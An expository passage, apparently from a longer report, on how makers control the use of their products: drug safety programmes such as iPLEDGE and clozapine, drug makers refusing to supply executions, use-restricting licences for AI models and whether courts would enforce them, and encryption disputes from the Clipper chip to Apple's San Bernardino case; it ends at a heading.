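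She and the dermatologist then separately enter her contraception in the database, and their entries for the main method must match. She also answers questions to show that she understands the risk. The pharmacist, at a certified pharmacy, requests an authorisation number from the system, which issues one only if every step is complete. She can get no more than 30 days' supply, and must collect it within seven days of giving the sample for her pregnancy test. Each month she takes another test and answers more questions. Most patients finish treatment in 15 to 20 weeks, but she must take one more pregnancy test after her last dose and another a month later.

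The programme became less strict in August 2026, under changes described in the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. Her dermatologist can now let her test at home once treatment has begun. If she misses the first seven-day window, she can retest immediately instead of waiting at least 19 days from her last test.

Wholesalers may supply isotretinoin only to certified pharmacies, so the restriction doesn't depend on taking careless pharmacists to court. But the system cannot confirm that a patient uses the contraception she reported. American inspectors who count missiles in foreign depots have a similar problem.

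### Whether iPLEDGE reduced exposed pregnancies

Looser programmes had gaps. From 1988 the manufacturer relied on education, consent forms and surveys, and an assessment presented in 2000 found that 36 per cent of women of childbearing age had not taken a pregnancy test before treatment. The next programme, in 2001, had doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to show that testing had been done. Well over 90 per cent of prescriptions had the sticker, but about 9 per cent of the women who reported getting one said they had not taken a test.

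iPLEDGE replaced the sticker with the database check in March 2006. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, compared the two programmes using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system. Their study covered 8,344 women who filled prescriptions in the two years before the change or the two years after it, and the researchers confirmed pregnancies from medical charts. They found 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment. The rate fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

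In the study's statistical model, the risk was 24 per cent lower under iPLEDGE, but the margin of error ran from a 64 per cent reduction to a 61 per cent increase, so the study was too small to rule out a large benefit. It also couldn't show how iPLEDGE compares with having no programme.

The seven manufacturers that jointly run iPLEDGE say it works. The IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) reports fewer than 1 pregnancy per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant in each recent reporting period. It compares this with 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44, but acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. The comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because most patients take isotretinoin for less than five months and the manufacturers' register includes only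 pregnancies that someone reports. The Kaiser researchers, who searched medical charts, found roughly three times the manufacturers' rate, though in earlier years.

The manufacturers' better evidence is that the programme detected at least 516 pregnancies in 16 years before the women had taken any of the drug. But about 180 pregnancies a year still occurred among patients, nearly all of them exposed to isotretinoin, even though pharmacies hardly ever dispensed it without authorisation. Patients and doctors mostly blamed failed contraception, failed abstinence or not using two methods, none of which a pharmacy's computer can prevent. According to the FDA's record, the chair of an FDA advisory committee suggested in 2011 that iPLEDGE may have ["maximized our ability to control people"].

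Foreign figures don't strengthen the case much. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* estimated between 3.5 and 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in Germany, and reported a similar American range based on notifications to the FDA. Canada's programme is voluntary, yet its rate was 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000, according to *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*. France's was below 1. These studies counted pregnancies differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the programmes. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme* found that Europe's 2018 rule changes had little effect in four countries. Pregnancy testing before the first dose clearly prevents some exposures, but nobody has shown that iPLEDGE's other requirements prevent many more.

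Those requirements also keep some patients from getting the drug. Under the old rules, 15 to 20 per cent of patients who could become pregnant missed their first seven-day window and had to wait. In a survey of 510 dermatologists cited in *Equity Evaluation*, about 30 per cent said they had sometimes not prescribed isotretinoin for severe acne because of the paperwork.

In December 2021 the manufacturers switched to a new database after their contractor withdrew, and many patients, doctors and pharmacists could not log in. The FDA proposed two temporary fixes, but the manufacturers said they couldn't introduce them quickly. The FDA had ordered the restriction, but it depended on the manufacturers to fix the system.

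### How the clozapine programme ended

The FDA can also end a REMS, as it did for clozapine in 2025. According to The Medical Letter (2025), clozapine is generally considered the most effective drug for schizophrenia. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Under a REMS that began in 2015, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and doctors had to report blood-test results before a pharmacy could dispense the drug.

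The FDA examined whether the risk had changed since it approved the drug in 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk better, and how consistently they tested their patients' blood. The evidence included published research, reports of side effects, and studies with a Boston hospital and the veterans' health service (FDA, 2025). Together the studies covered 20 years.

The risk remained, and was still greatest in the first months of treatment. But doctors knew much more about it, and their training and guidelines now covered it. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, patients and carers said the programme sometimes blocked access to clozapine. The advisers generally agreed that blood tests should continue, but thought reporting the results to a REMS was no longer necessary.

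The FDA announced on 24 February 2025 that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS, the drug's safety programme, and it formally removed the programme on 13 June (*Information on Clozapine*). The label still recommends blood tests, but the decision to prescribe the drug now rests with the doctor alone (Kuntz 2025, *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS*).

For most of those 20 years doctors had to test their patients, so this evidence cannot show how many will keep testing when no pharmacist checks. Still, the FDA had to give reasons that outsiders could examine, and it separated the useful precaution, the blood test, from the system for enforcing it.

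### What the maker still does not control

Before a pharmacist dispenses isotretinoin, iPLEDGE checks the patient's enrolment, counselling and, where relevant, pregnancy test and contraception. It doesn't check whether the patient has acne, the condition the FDA approved the drug to treat. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for conditions the FDA hasn't approved it for, which is known as off-label prescribing. They use isotretinoin against neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and for some inherited skin disorders. A manufacturer generally may not promote off-label uses, but it can't forbid them.

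The case for leaving this choice to doctors is strong. A doctor can examine the patient and compare the alternatives, while the manufacturer never meets the patient. This is partly why courts call the doctor a "learned intermediary". Manufacturers also have little reason to pay for trials of a cheap old drug in a rare disease. If they could forbid every use they had not tested, some patients would lose their best treatment.

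But evidence for off-label uses is often limited, and a safety programme designed for the approved patients can miss people who take the drug off-label. Mycophenolate, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, can cause miscarriage and birth defects. Its REMS made only recommendations, perhaps because few people have transplants, but as Brown and colleagues pointed out, many patients take it off-label for lupus. By contrast, three related drugs for multiple myeloma had some of the strictest programmes, although few women who could become pregnant have that cancer.

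### Safety rules as a way to block competitors

Restricted distribution also gave manufacturers a way to delay competition. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug has to test it against the original, and normally buys samples from a wholesaler. If a REMS stops the wholesaler from selling them, the company must ask the brand manufacturer, which has a financial reason to refuse. Some manufacturers refused, saying that the safety programme did not allow the sale. By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that could not get samples. Mylan, a generic manufacturer, sued Celgene in 2014 over samples of two of the myeloma drugs, thalidomide and lenalidomide, and the companies settled in 2019.

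Congress had already barred manufacturers from using these safety requirements to block or delay generic drugs, but the ban gave generic companies no clear way to get samples. The CREATES Act of December 2019 let them sue a manufacturer that does not provide enough samples on commercially reasonable terms. If the drug has a restrictive REMS, the generic company must first get FDA authorisation, which depends on safe handling. A court can order the manufacturer to supply the samples, pay legal costs, and pay a penalty of up to the revenue the drug earned during the delay.

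Congress also amended the REMS law itself. The U.S. Code now states that providing samples does not violate a REMS. It also lets a generic company use its own safety system, if that system is equally safe, without negotiating a shared one with its competitor or seeking a waiver.

Some manufacturers withheld samples from generic companies without a safety programme to cite. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals, run by Martin Shkreli, raised the price of Daraprim, an antiparasitic drug with no REMS, to $750 a pill. Its distribution contracts kept the drug away from generic companies. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that the scheme broke competition law and banned Shkreli from the drug industry for life. The CREATES Act also covers drugs without a REMS. A maker's power to choose its buyers is useful for safety, but it also protects the maker's profits, so someone else has to be able to check its reasons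 for refusing a sale.

### Drugs for executions

Some manufacturers have restricted their drugs because they objected to how the drugs were being used. Oklahoma first used the sedative pentobarbital in an execution in December 2010. Other states followed in 2011, after the only American manufacturer of their previous sedative stopped making it. They used Nembutal, a brand of pentobarbital made by the Danish company Lundbeck. Lundbeck protested, but at first said it could not control what happened to the drug once it was sold.

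That July, under pressure from campaigners, Lundbeck began supplying Nembutal only through a specialty pharmacy that shipped directly to approved customers. It reviewed every order and refused those from prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers had to sign a promise, similar to the one in an end-user certificate, not to pass the drug on without permission. Lundbeck sold the product to Akorn later that year, and Akorn agreed to keep the restrictions.

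Pfizer followed in May 2016 with limits on seven drugs that states used or might use in executions. It sold them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers that agreed not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patient care. By then more than twenty American and European manufacturers had adopted similar restrictions, and states could no longer openly buy any FDA-approved drug for an execution.

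These contracts did not always work. In 2016 Arkansas bought a Pfizer-made paralytic from the wholesaler McKesson, which later said the state had misled it about the drug's intended use. McKesson refunded the money, but Arkansas kept the drug. In April 2017 a judge barred the state from using it, the state's supreme court lifted the ban, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days.

The manufacturer Alvogen did better in Nevada in 2018. It argued that the state had bought its sedative through a wholesaler by subterfuge, knowing that Alvogen prohibited its use in executions. A judge blocked the use of the drug hours before a planned execution. In both cases, as with Lexmark's toner cartridges, the final buyer had not signed the maker's contract. Alvogen got around this problem by challenging how Nevada had acquired the drug.

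States also found other supplies and methods. Texas and several others turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and are outside the big manufacturers' contracts. Many states passed laws to keep their suppliers secret. Some switched to the sedative midazolam, and executions using it went badly wrong in Oklahoma and Arizona in 2014. In 2015 the Supreme Court still allowed Oklahoma to keep using it, by five votes to four. Alabama carried out the first execution by nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. Idaho passed a law that year making the firing squad its main method from July 2026.

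The number of executions in the United States fell from 43 in 2011 to 11 in 2021. The drug restrictions contributed to the fall, but so did a long decline in death sentences and, at the end, the pandemic. In 2025 the number rose above 45, more than in 2011, when Lundbeck acted. The restrictions had more effect in some states than others. Ohio executed no one between July 2018 and the start of 2026, and its governor repeatedly postponed executions because drugs were hard to get. Elsewhere, the manufacturers mostly kept their own products out of executions but did not stop the executions.

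### Safety limits and moral limits

A safety limit is meant to prevent harm when someone uses a product for an acceptable purpose, while a moral limit rules out the purpose itself. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the product worked perfectly. If isotretinoin no longer harmed fetuses, nobody would need iPLEDGE. But Lundbeck would still have refused to sell a sedative for executions even if it killed every prisoner quickly and painlessly.

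Evidence therefore plays a different part in each. The FDA could conclude from 20 years of data on clozapine that its programme was no longer worth the trouble. No comparable study could show Pfizer that its limit was unnecessary, though evidence that the restrictions led to more painful executions might make the company reconsider them. The users' interests also differ. A woman taking isotretinoin usually wants to avoid the same harm as the manufacturer, even if she resents the monthly tests. A prison planning an execution has an aim the manufacturer rejects, and so a reason to evade the limit.

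A manufacturer's knowledge of its product can support a safety limit, but it gives the company no special authority on whether the state should execute people. The better argument for a moral limit is that a company and its staff should be free not to take part in something they think is wrong. This argument clearly justifies refusing to sell to a prison. It justifies controlling what later owners do less strongly, though a refusal would have little effect without some control over resale.

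The main objection is that a company cutting off the drugs is obstructing a lawful democratic decision, because voters and legislatures in these states have chosen to keep the death penalty and the courts allow it. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2015, Justice Samuel Alito described the campaign to cut off supplies as a "guerrilla war against the death penalty". The companies can reply that a law permitting executions does not oblige any particular business to supply the drugs. That reply is convincing when the state has other options, as most of these states did, but it would be much weaker if one company controlled something the state could not replace.

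In practice the two kinds of limit can overlap. In 2013 Missouri planned to execute a man with propofol, a common anaesthetic that American hospitals imported mostly from Europe. The European Union was considering limiting exports of the drug if a state used it in an execution, which could have left surgical patients without it. Missouri's governor called off the execution. The manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, had objected to the use of its drug in executions, but it could also point to a danger to patients that supporters of the death penalty had reason to take seriously.

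## Software and model licences that forbid harmful uses

A drug manufacturer can stop shipping to a buyer it objects to, but a programmer who has published source code cannot cut off the supply, because anyone with a copy can make another. The licence is the programmer's remaining means of control, and programmers have long disagreed about whether it should ever restrict what people do with a program.

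### The freedom to run a program

The free software movement, which Richard Stallman started in the 1980s, holds that users should control their software. Its first principle, "freedom 0", is the freedom to run a program as you wish, for any purpose. Stallman defended it in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, an essay dated 2012 in the GNU Project's *Essays and Articles*. He argued that licence terms banning particular uses would achieve little and could wreck the free software community.

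Stallman thinks some bans would be useless. A term against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A term against torture would fill a gap, since states often condone torture by their own security forces, but the developer would have to enforce it in the torturing state's own courts. American courts have dismissed suits by torture victims on the ground that their treatment was a national security secret, and he expects they would also dismiss a suit over a software licence.

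Other bans raise the question of whose ethics should apply. PETA, an animal-rights group, proposed a licence that would forbid using software to cause pain to animals with a spine. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and would not want PETA to succeed. He is also not a pacifist, and has encouraged several armies to adopt free software. He doesn't expect his readers to share all these opinions, and he thinks such disagreement is the problem with bans on use. An operating system combines hundreds of components by different people. If each author could add a ban, users would have to check many licences before every task, and might find that one program can't be used to process pork and another can't be used to process spinach. He predicts that most users would give up and buy proprietary software.

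Stallman's last argument is about makers' power over users. He says nobody should accept a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write, even though someone could use it to write an order to torture a dissident. He does accept that developers may influence use by choosing which features to build. On that reasoning, an AI developer could presumably train a model to refuse some requests, as long as users were free to train the refusals out.

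The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, arrived at the same rule for a more commercial reason. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) says a licence may not exclude any person, group or "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. According to its explanatory notes, the aim was for commercial users to join the community. The definition also rules out licences that depend on a click on "I agree", because some ways of distributing software have no place for one. A licence that meets the definition therefore lacks the step that would most easily turn its terms into a contract.

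Stallman's case is strongest when the user is a government that breaks the rules and controls the courts, and weaker when the user is a company whose lawyers read licences. His argument about hundreds of components assumes that many authors would write different bans, so it is weaker against a single narrow ban that they all shared.

### "Good, not Evil"

Programmers who reject freedom 0 write what they call ethical source licences. An early example is the licence for JSON, a format for passing data between servers and web pages. The licence took a standard permissive text and added that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) supports licences that restrict use but cites this one as a warning, pointing out that most users can convince themselves that they aren't doing evil.

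The Hippocratic License, which the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, forbade using the licensed software to harm people in violation of the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration gives a judge a text to consult, but it was written mainly with governments in mind, and reasonable people could still disagree about whether, say, a particular immigration database breaches it.

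The case for such licences begins with developers' freedom to keep their work to themselves. If they may do that, it seems harsh to stop them from giving it away on the condition that nobody uses it to hurt people. Contractor and colleagues also argue that legislation lags behind AI, and that without use restrictions a cautious developer must either release a model to everyone or hold it back, as OpenAI at first did with its full GPT-2 language model. They add that the developer's wishes matter more in practice when a model is expensive to recreate. GPT-3 reportedly cost over $10 million to train, so a user who disliked its terms could not simply build another.

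Critics answer that "harm" is too contested for a private party to define. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a test from the researcher Kevin Klyman. He argues that a developer can justify restricting conduct only if the rule is clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. This test would allow a ban on exploiting children but not a ban on harm in general.

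The sample clauses that Contractor and colleagues drafted vary widely in how easily a judge could apply them. One forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", but rival political parties would each say that the other's leaflets fit that description. Another covers a weather model trained on data from the northeastern United States and forbids using it to forecast the weather anywhere else, which a judge could apply by checking what area a forecast covered.

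The weather clause is a safety limit like those the FDA sets, because it rests on a known flaw in the product. Such clauses are easier to write but can still forbid too much. One sample forbids using an image-captioning model to help visually impaired people, because the model always produces a description, even of objects that were not in its training data. The ban would protect a blind man crossing a road, but it would also stop him from using the model to sort his holiday photographs.

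### How a RAIL works

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, applies the ethical source idea to AI models. The best-known family, OpenRAIL, includes the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model.

The grant lets anyone use, alter and distribute the model, including for profit. The word "Open" means there are no further limits, such as the research-only rule in some other RAILs. The licence also lists forbidden uses, which in BLOOM's case include breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information to harm people, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same list on the recipient. This duty is modelled on "copyleft" software licences, which use a similar one to keep later versions of a program open.

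Suppose a firm adapts BLOOM to sort insurance claims and sells the result to an insurer. The firm may set its own price, but its contract must repeat the licence's list of forbidden uses, so the insurer may not use the model to predict which customers will commit fraud. If the firm leaves the list out, the insurer may never learn of it, and BLOOM's developers would be in the same position as the drone maker.

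*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences that forbid harmful uses into 22 types. Nearly all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most covered privacy. Only three restricted military uses: those for Meta's Llama 2 language model, for the robotics platform GRID, and for models and data from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. One, who works on robots, had needed terms about destroying property and injuring people that other licences lacked.

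McDuff and colleagues want standard clauses with some room for customisation, because users who meet a differently worded list of restrictions with every model may stop reading them. Standard wording would also partly answer Stallman's objection about incompatible bans, but not his objection to developers having the power to restrict use at all.

### How many models carry restrictions

RAILs spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues report that they covered 1 per cent of licensed models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in September 2022 and 24 per cent (41,700 of about 174,000) in January 2024. Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator released under a RAIL, and from the many models built on it. RAILs ranked only fourth by downloads, behind two permissive software licences and the Creative Commons family.

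The share of models under RAILs then fell. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAILs covered 12.1 per cent of the licensed models and conventional open-source licences 61.5 per cent. The number of models under RAILs had nearly doubled since early 2024, to roughly 79,000, but the rest of the field had grown faster. Some developers had also dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with them and its later R1 model under the permissive MIT licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues suspect that developers hesitate to use terms that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

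The best figures for 2026 come from Chae and colleagues, who examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January. About a fifth carried use restrictions. 17.8 per cent had them in a custom licence, and another 3.4 per cent were versions of Google's Gemma, which has a separate use policy. Permissive licences covered 61.4 per cent. Because the sample was chosen by popularity, not ability, and includes older models such as Meta's OPT, the share with restrictions could be quite different among the most capable open-weight models.

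Alibaba's Qwen family, which made up 19.2 per cent of the list, is hard to classify. Most Qwen models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Alibaba also publishes a usage policy on its website, which the models' documentation and licences don't mention. Chae and colleagues counted these models as unrestricted.

### How the restrictions get lost

The duty to pass on the list works only if people obey it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, gives some idea of how often they don't. It compared 320,065 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that 15 per cent had a different licence. Most changes were from restrictive terms to looser ones. Models based on Gemma that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which bans sexual chatbots, as Gemma's licence does, or requires that later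 recipients get a copy of Gemma's terms.

Licence restrictions appear to be lost far more often once someone builds a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into about 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application, permissive terms replaced restrictive ones. Of the links from models with AI-specific licences, only 0.4 per cent led to a project with a licence of the same kind. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and put the equivalent figure at 4.2 per cent. It also found that, of 321 licensed applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with a RAIL, 314 did not carry the RAIL forward.

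The researchers tracked licence labels, so their figures don't show that 96 per cent of developers broke a licence. A developer can reasonably put an MIT label on code that merely fetches StarCoder from Hugging Face when it runs, because the user then receives the model from its original source, under its original terms. Fine-tuned models are better evidence of breach, because whoever publishes one is distributing an altered copy. In either case, someone who reads only the label on the finished product won't learn that any use is forbidden.

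Many developers seem to have ignored licence restrictions or not noticed them, rather than moving to proprietary software as Stallman expected. Software companies have tools that scan a project for conflicting licences, but as Jewitt and colleagues note, no such tool follows a licence from a dataset through a model to an application. Detecting a forbidden use is harder still, because a scan can reveal that a program includes a restricted model but not whether the program's owner is using it to harass someone. McDuff and colleagues (2025) call the tools for detecting such uses "severely lacking". They suggest borrowing methods that identify a model by its behaviour or put hidden marks in its output, though these would show where a text or picture came from rather than why someone made it.

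### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Contractor and colleagues list what a licence must contain at minimum, starting with a licensor who holds exclusive legal rights. Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that AI developers probably don't have such rights in their models' weights.

American copyright protects what human authors create. Developers choose the data and the training method, but a largely automatic process sets the billions of individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer to a client who gives instructions to an artist. The U.S. Copyright Office says that giving such instructions does not make the client the author. Henderson and Lemley also think weights may be only procedures or methods of operation, which copyright excludes.

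Courts extend copyright to compiled software, which is also an unreadable string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, whereas weights have no such human-written source. A developer could claim that the weights contain copyrighted training data, but it rarely owns that data, and copyright holders make much the same argument in their suits against AI companies. The short program that runs the weights is probably protected, but users can easily replace it with another.

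No court has settled the question, and the answer may differ between countries. European law has a separate database right, which rewards investment rather than creativity. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that this right could cover a model's weights as a collection of retrievable numbers.

Even if copyright does protect weights, a developer could not necessarily use it against every breach. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the leading case on open licences, a company had used files from free model-train software without giving the credit that the licence required. The Federal Circuit held that the licence's terms were enforceable copyright conditions, so ignoring them could be infringement and not just breach of contract. Those terms governed how people copied and distributed the files, as does a RAIL's requirement to pass on its list of banned uses. The bans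 themselves look more like the ban on automated players in World of Warcraft, which the Ninth Circuit treated as only a contractual promise. A firm that strips the list from a model and republishes it may therefore face a stronger copyright claim than one that keeps the list but uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

Developers must then rely on contract. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must accept the terms first. But people often upload copies of open-weight models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and whoever downloads one of those has made no agreement with the developer. A policy that is only posted on a website is weaker still, because American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no real notice of. Chae and colleagues add that a separate policy like Qwen's conflicts with the Apache licence beside it, which grants broad rights without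 requiring the user to accept anything.

Federal copyright law can also override a contract, under a doctrine called preemption, if the contract in effect creates a private copyright. The website Genius, which publishes song lyrics it doesn't own, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions, and lost for this reason in 2022. Other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which held that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright and so normally survives. Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to have its greatest effect on terms that forbid using a model's output to train a competitor, but they accept that some narrow terms on responsible use might survive.

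Under a typical licence, only the rights owner or someone the owner appoints can sue to enforce it. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic image may be the person the ban was meant to protect, but she can't enforce it because she is not a party to the licence. The developer can sue, but has usually lost little money and would gain little from a lawsuit.

Supporters of these licences have several answers. Contractor and colleagues think big organisations will largely comply without enforcement, because their lawyers check the licence of every tool and avoid anything that might end in litigation. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but not for an anonymous harasser. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache licence to cover rights other than copyright, attaching the usage policy to it, and having users acknowledge the restrictions when they download a model. That would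 resolve the conflict in Qwen's terms and bind more of the people who get a model from its official page, but not those who get it from someone else.

A legislature can strengthen a licence further. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of covered systems to make their licensees preserve the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This resembles a REMS, in which the US drug regulator requires a manufacturer to manage a drug's risks. Henderson and Lemley are wary even of licence terms backed by statute. They would rather have statutes forbid harmful uses directly, which would bind everyone, including people who never accepted a licence.

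### Enforcement so far

In 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term. They thought this was significant because the companies could afford lawyers and had clear violations to choose from. Licences for open image generators almost always forbade making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users did it anyway. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images, but the suit relied on California's business law rather than on a licence.

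Meta tried a different legal route in March 2023, sending copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model. It eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices. Meta was trying to control who had the model, which is easier than controlling what they did with it.

Hugging Face has had more success, because it can delete a model from its own site without asking a judge. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), it removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. One was a singing model. Staff decided that people were clearly using it for political purposes, which the custom licence of one of its components forbade. The component's author had set a limit that Hugging Face enforced against someone else's model. Stallman had warned about users having to obey every component's separate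 rules, and here the rule restricted political expression about a head of state.

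## Encryption: makers who give up the power to control use

Hugging Face could delete a model it objected to because the file was on its own site. The makers of some messaging apps have deliberately given up that kind of power. They carry their users' messages but cannot read them, so they cannot block the ones they would object to. They argue that if they kept any such power, someone else could get hold of it and misuse it.

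### How end-to-end encryption works

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Many online services hold the keys, so they can read what their customers store or send. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end have the keys.

Suppose Ana sends Ben a photograph through an end-to-end encrypted app. Their phones agree on a fresh key for the exchange without revealing it to the company. Ana's phone scrambles the photograph, the company's server passes it on, and Ben's phone unscrambles it. Both phones then delete the key. This practice, called forward secrecy, means that someone who steals either phone's long-term keys next year can't use them to read this year's messages.

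The company can close a user's account if another user complains. But it can't block only illegal photographs, because it can't tell an encrypted picture of child abuse on its server from an encrypted picture of a birthday cake. It can forbid a use in its terms, but it will rarely know when someone breaks them.

### Export licences and Bernstein's program

In the early 1990s, Americans could encrypt their messages as strongly as they liked, but the government treated encryption products as munitions. Anyone who exported one, or put a free encryption program on the internet for download, needed a State Department licence. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the threat of losing foreign sales discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

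The government wanted the controls because it intercepted foreign communications to follow armies, terrorists and drug smugglers, and good encryption would make those communications unreadable. But the controls also applied to academic work. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, instructions in English and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and he sued.

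In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion held that the licensing rules for source code were a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants could not appeal to a court, and applications referred to the president had no deadline. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as economists use graphs. She wrote that source code's ability to control a computer does not remove its protection as speech.

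The opinion lost its force as precedent when the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries, usually after a technical review. Programmers could publish free source code if they told the Bureau where to find it. Foreign governments could buy ordinary retail products, but most other sales to them still required a licence. The change had commercial as well as legal causes, since American software firms wanted foreign customers and the European Union was loosening its own controls.

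### The Clipper chip

The government had also tried to make strong encryption that it could decrypt. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative called the Clipper chip. The government persuaded AT&T to use it, partly by agreeing to buy many of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

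Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a user's key. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and a locked copy of that call's key. Police with legal authority to listen would intercept the block, read the serial number and ask both agencies for their halves, which together would unlock the call's key.

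A receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless it got a block that looked valid. But it tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try false blocks until one passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police could not use the block to decrypt it.

NIST, the government's standards agency, replied in June 1994 with its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that the trick did not expose anyone's calls and, by Blaze's own estimate, could take 28 minutes, far too long to wait before a conversation. It added that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would probably use a different device. This was a fair answer to Blaze's paper, but it conceded one of the main objections to Clipper, that criminals had no reason to choose encryption the government had announced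 it could read.

Blaze doesn't think his discovery caused Clipper to fail. The government would have had to protect a growing database of keys, and the chip required expensive hardware for a job that software was starting to do almost for free. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip, and the government gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade.

The FBI had warned in 1992 that encryption and other new technology would leave at most 40 per cent of wiretaps intelligible within three years, but that didn't happen. According to Blaze, police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from the evidence. They could often get messages from a computer at one end, before encryption or after decryption. These figures don't show that the FBI's later warnings were wrong, because they date from before end-to-end encrypted messaging became common and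 leave out wiretaps that police never requested, expecting to hear nothing useful.

### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people at an office party in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used, but could not unlock it. In February 2016 Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to give the FBI "reasonable technical assistance" (DW, *Apple refuses court order*, 2016).

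Apple had no copy of the key to the phone's data, so the FBI wanted to guess the passcode. The iPhone's hardware allowed about one guess every 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 14 minutes. But the software added longer delays after wrong guesses and could erase the phone's data after ten. The FBI asked Apple to write a version of the operating system that removed those protections and let a computer enter the guesses.

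Apple had no key to hand over, but it didn't claim that it was unable to help. The Los Angeles Times' *Apple doubles down on idea that helping unlock iPhone would be dangerous* (2016) reported that Apple accepted it could make software to help unlock the phone but thought doing so would be dangerous. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) argued that the same tool could unlock any number of phones and that there was "no way to guarantee" that the government would use it only once.

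An engineer can check a company's claim that it cannot comply, but a refusal to comply rests on a judgement about risks, which other people may reasonably weigh differently. One writer on Lawfare, a site about national-security law, objected that Apple was preventing the public from deciding, through its elected representatives, how to balance privacy and safety. Apple could answer that it was challenging the order in court, as any company may, and that Congress had not passed a law requiring such software. The government was relying on a general statute from 1789.

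The courts never settled the matter, because the government withdrew its request in March 2016 after an outside party helped the FBI get into the phone.

### Britain's order to Apple

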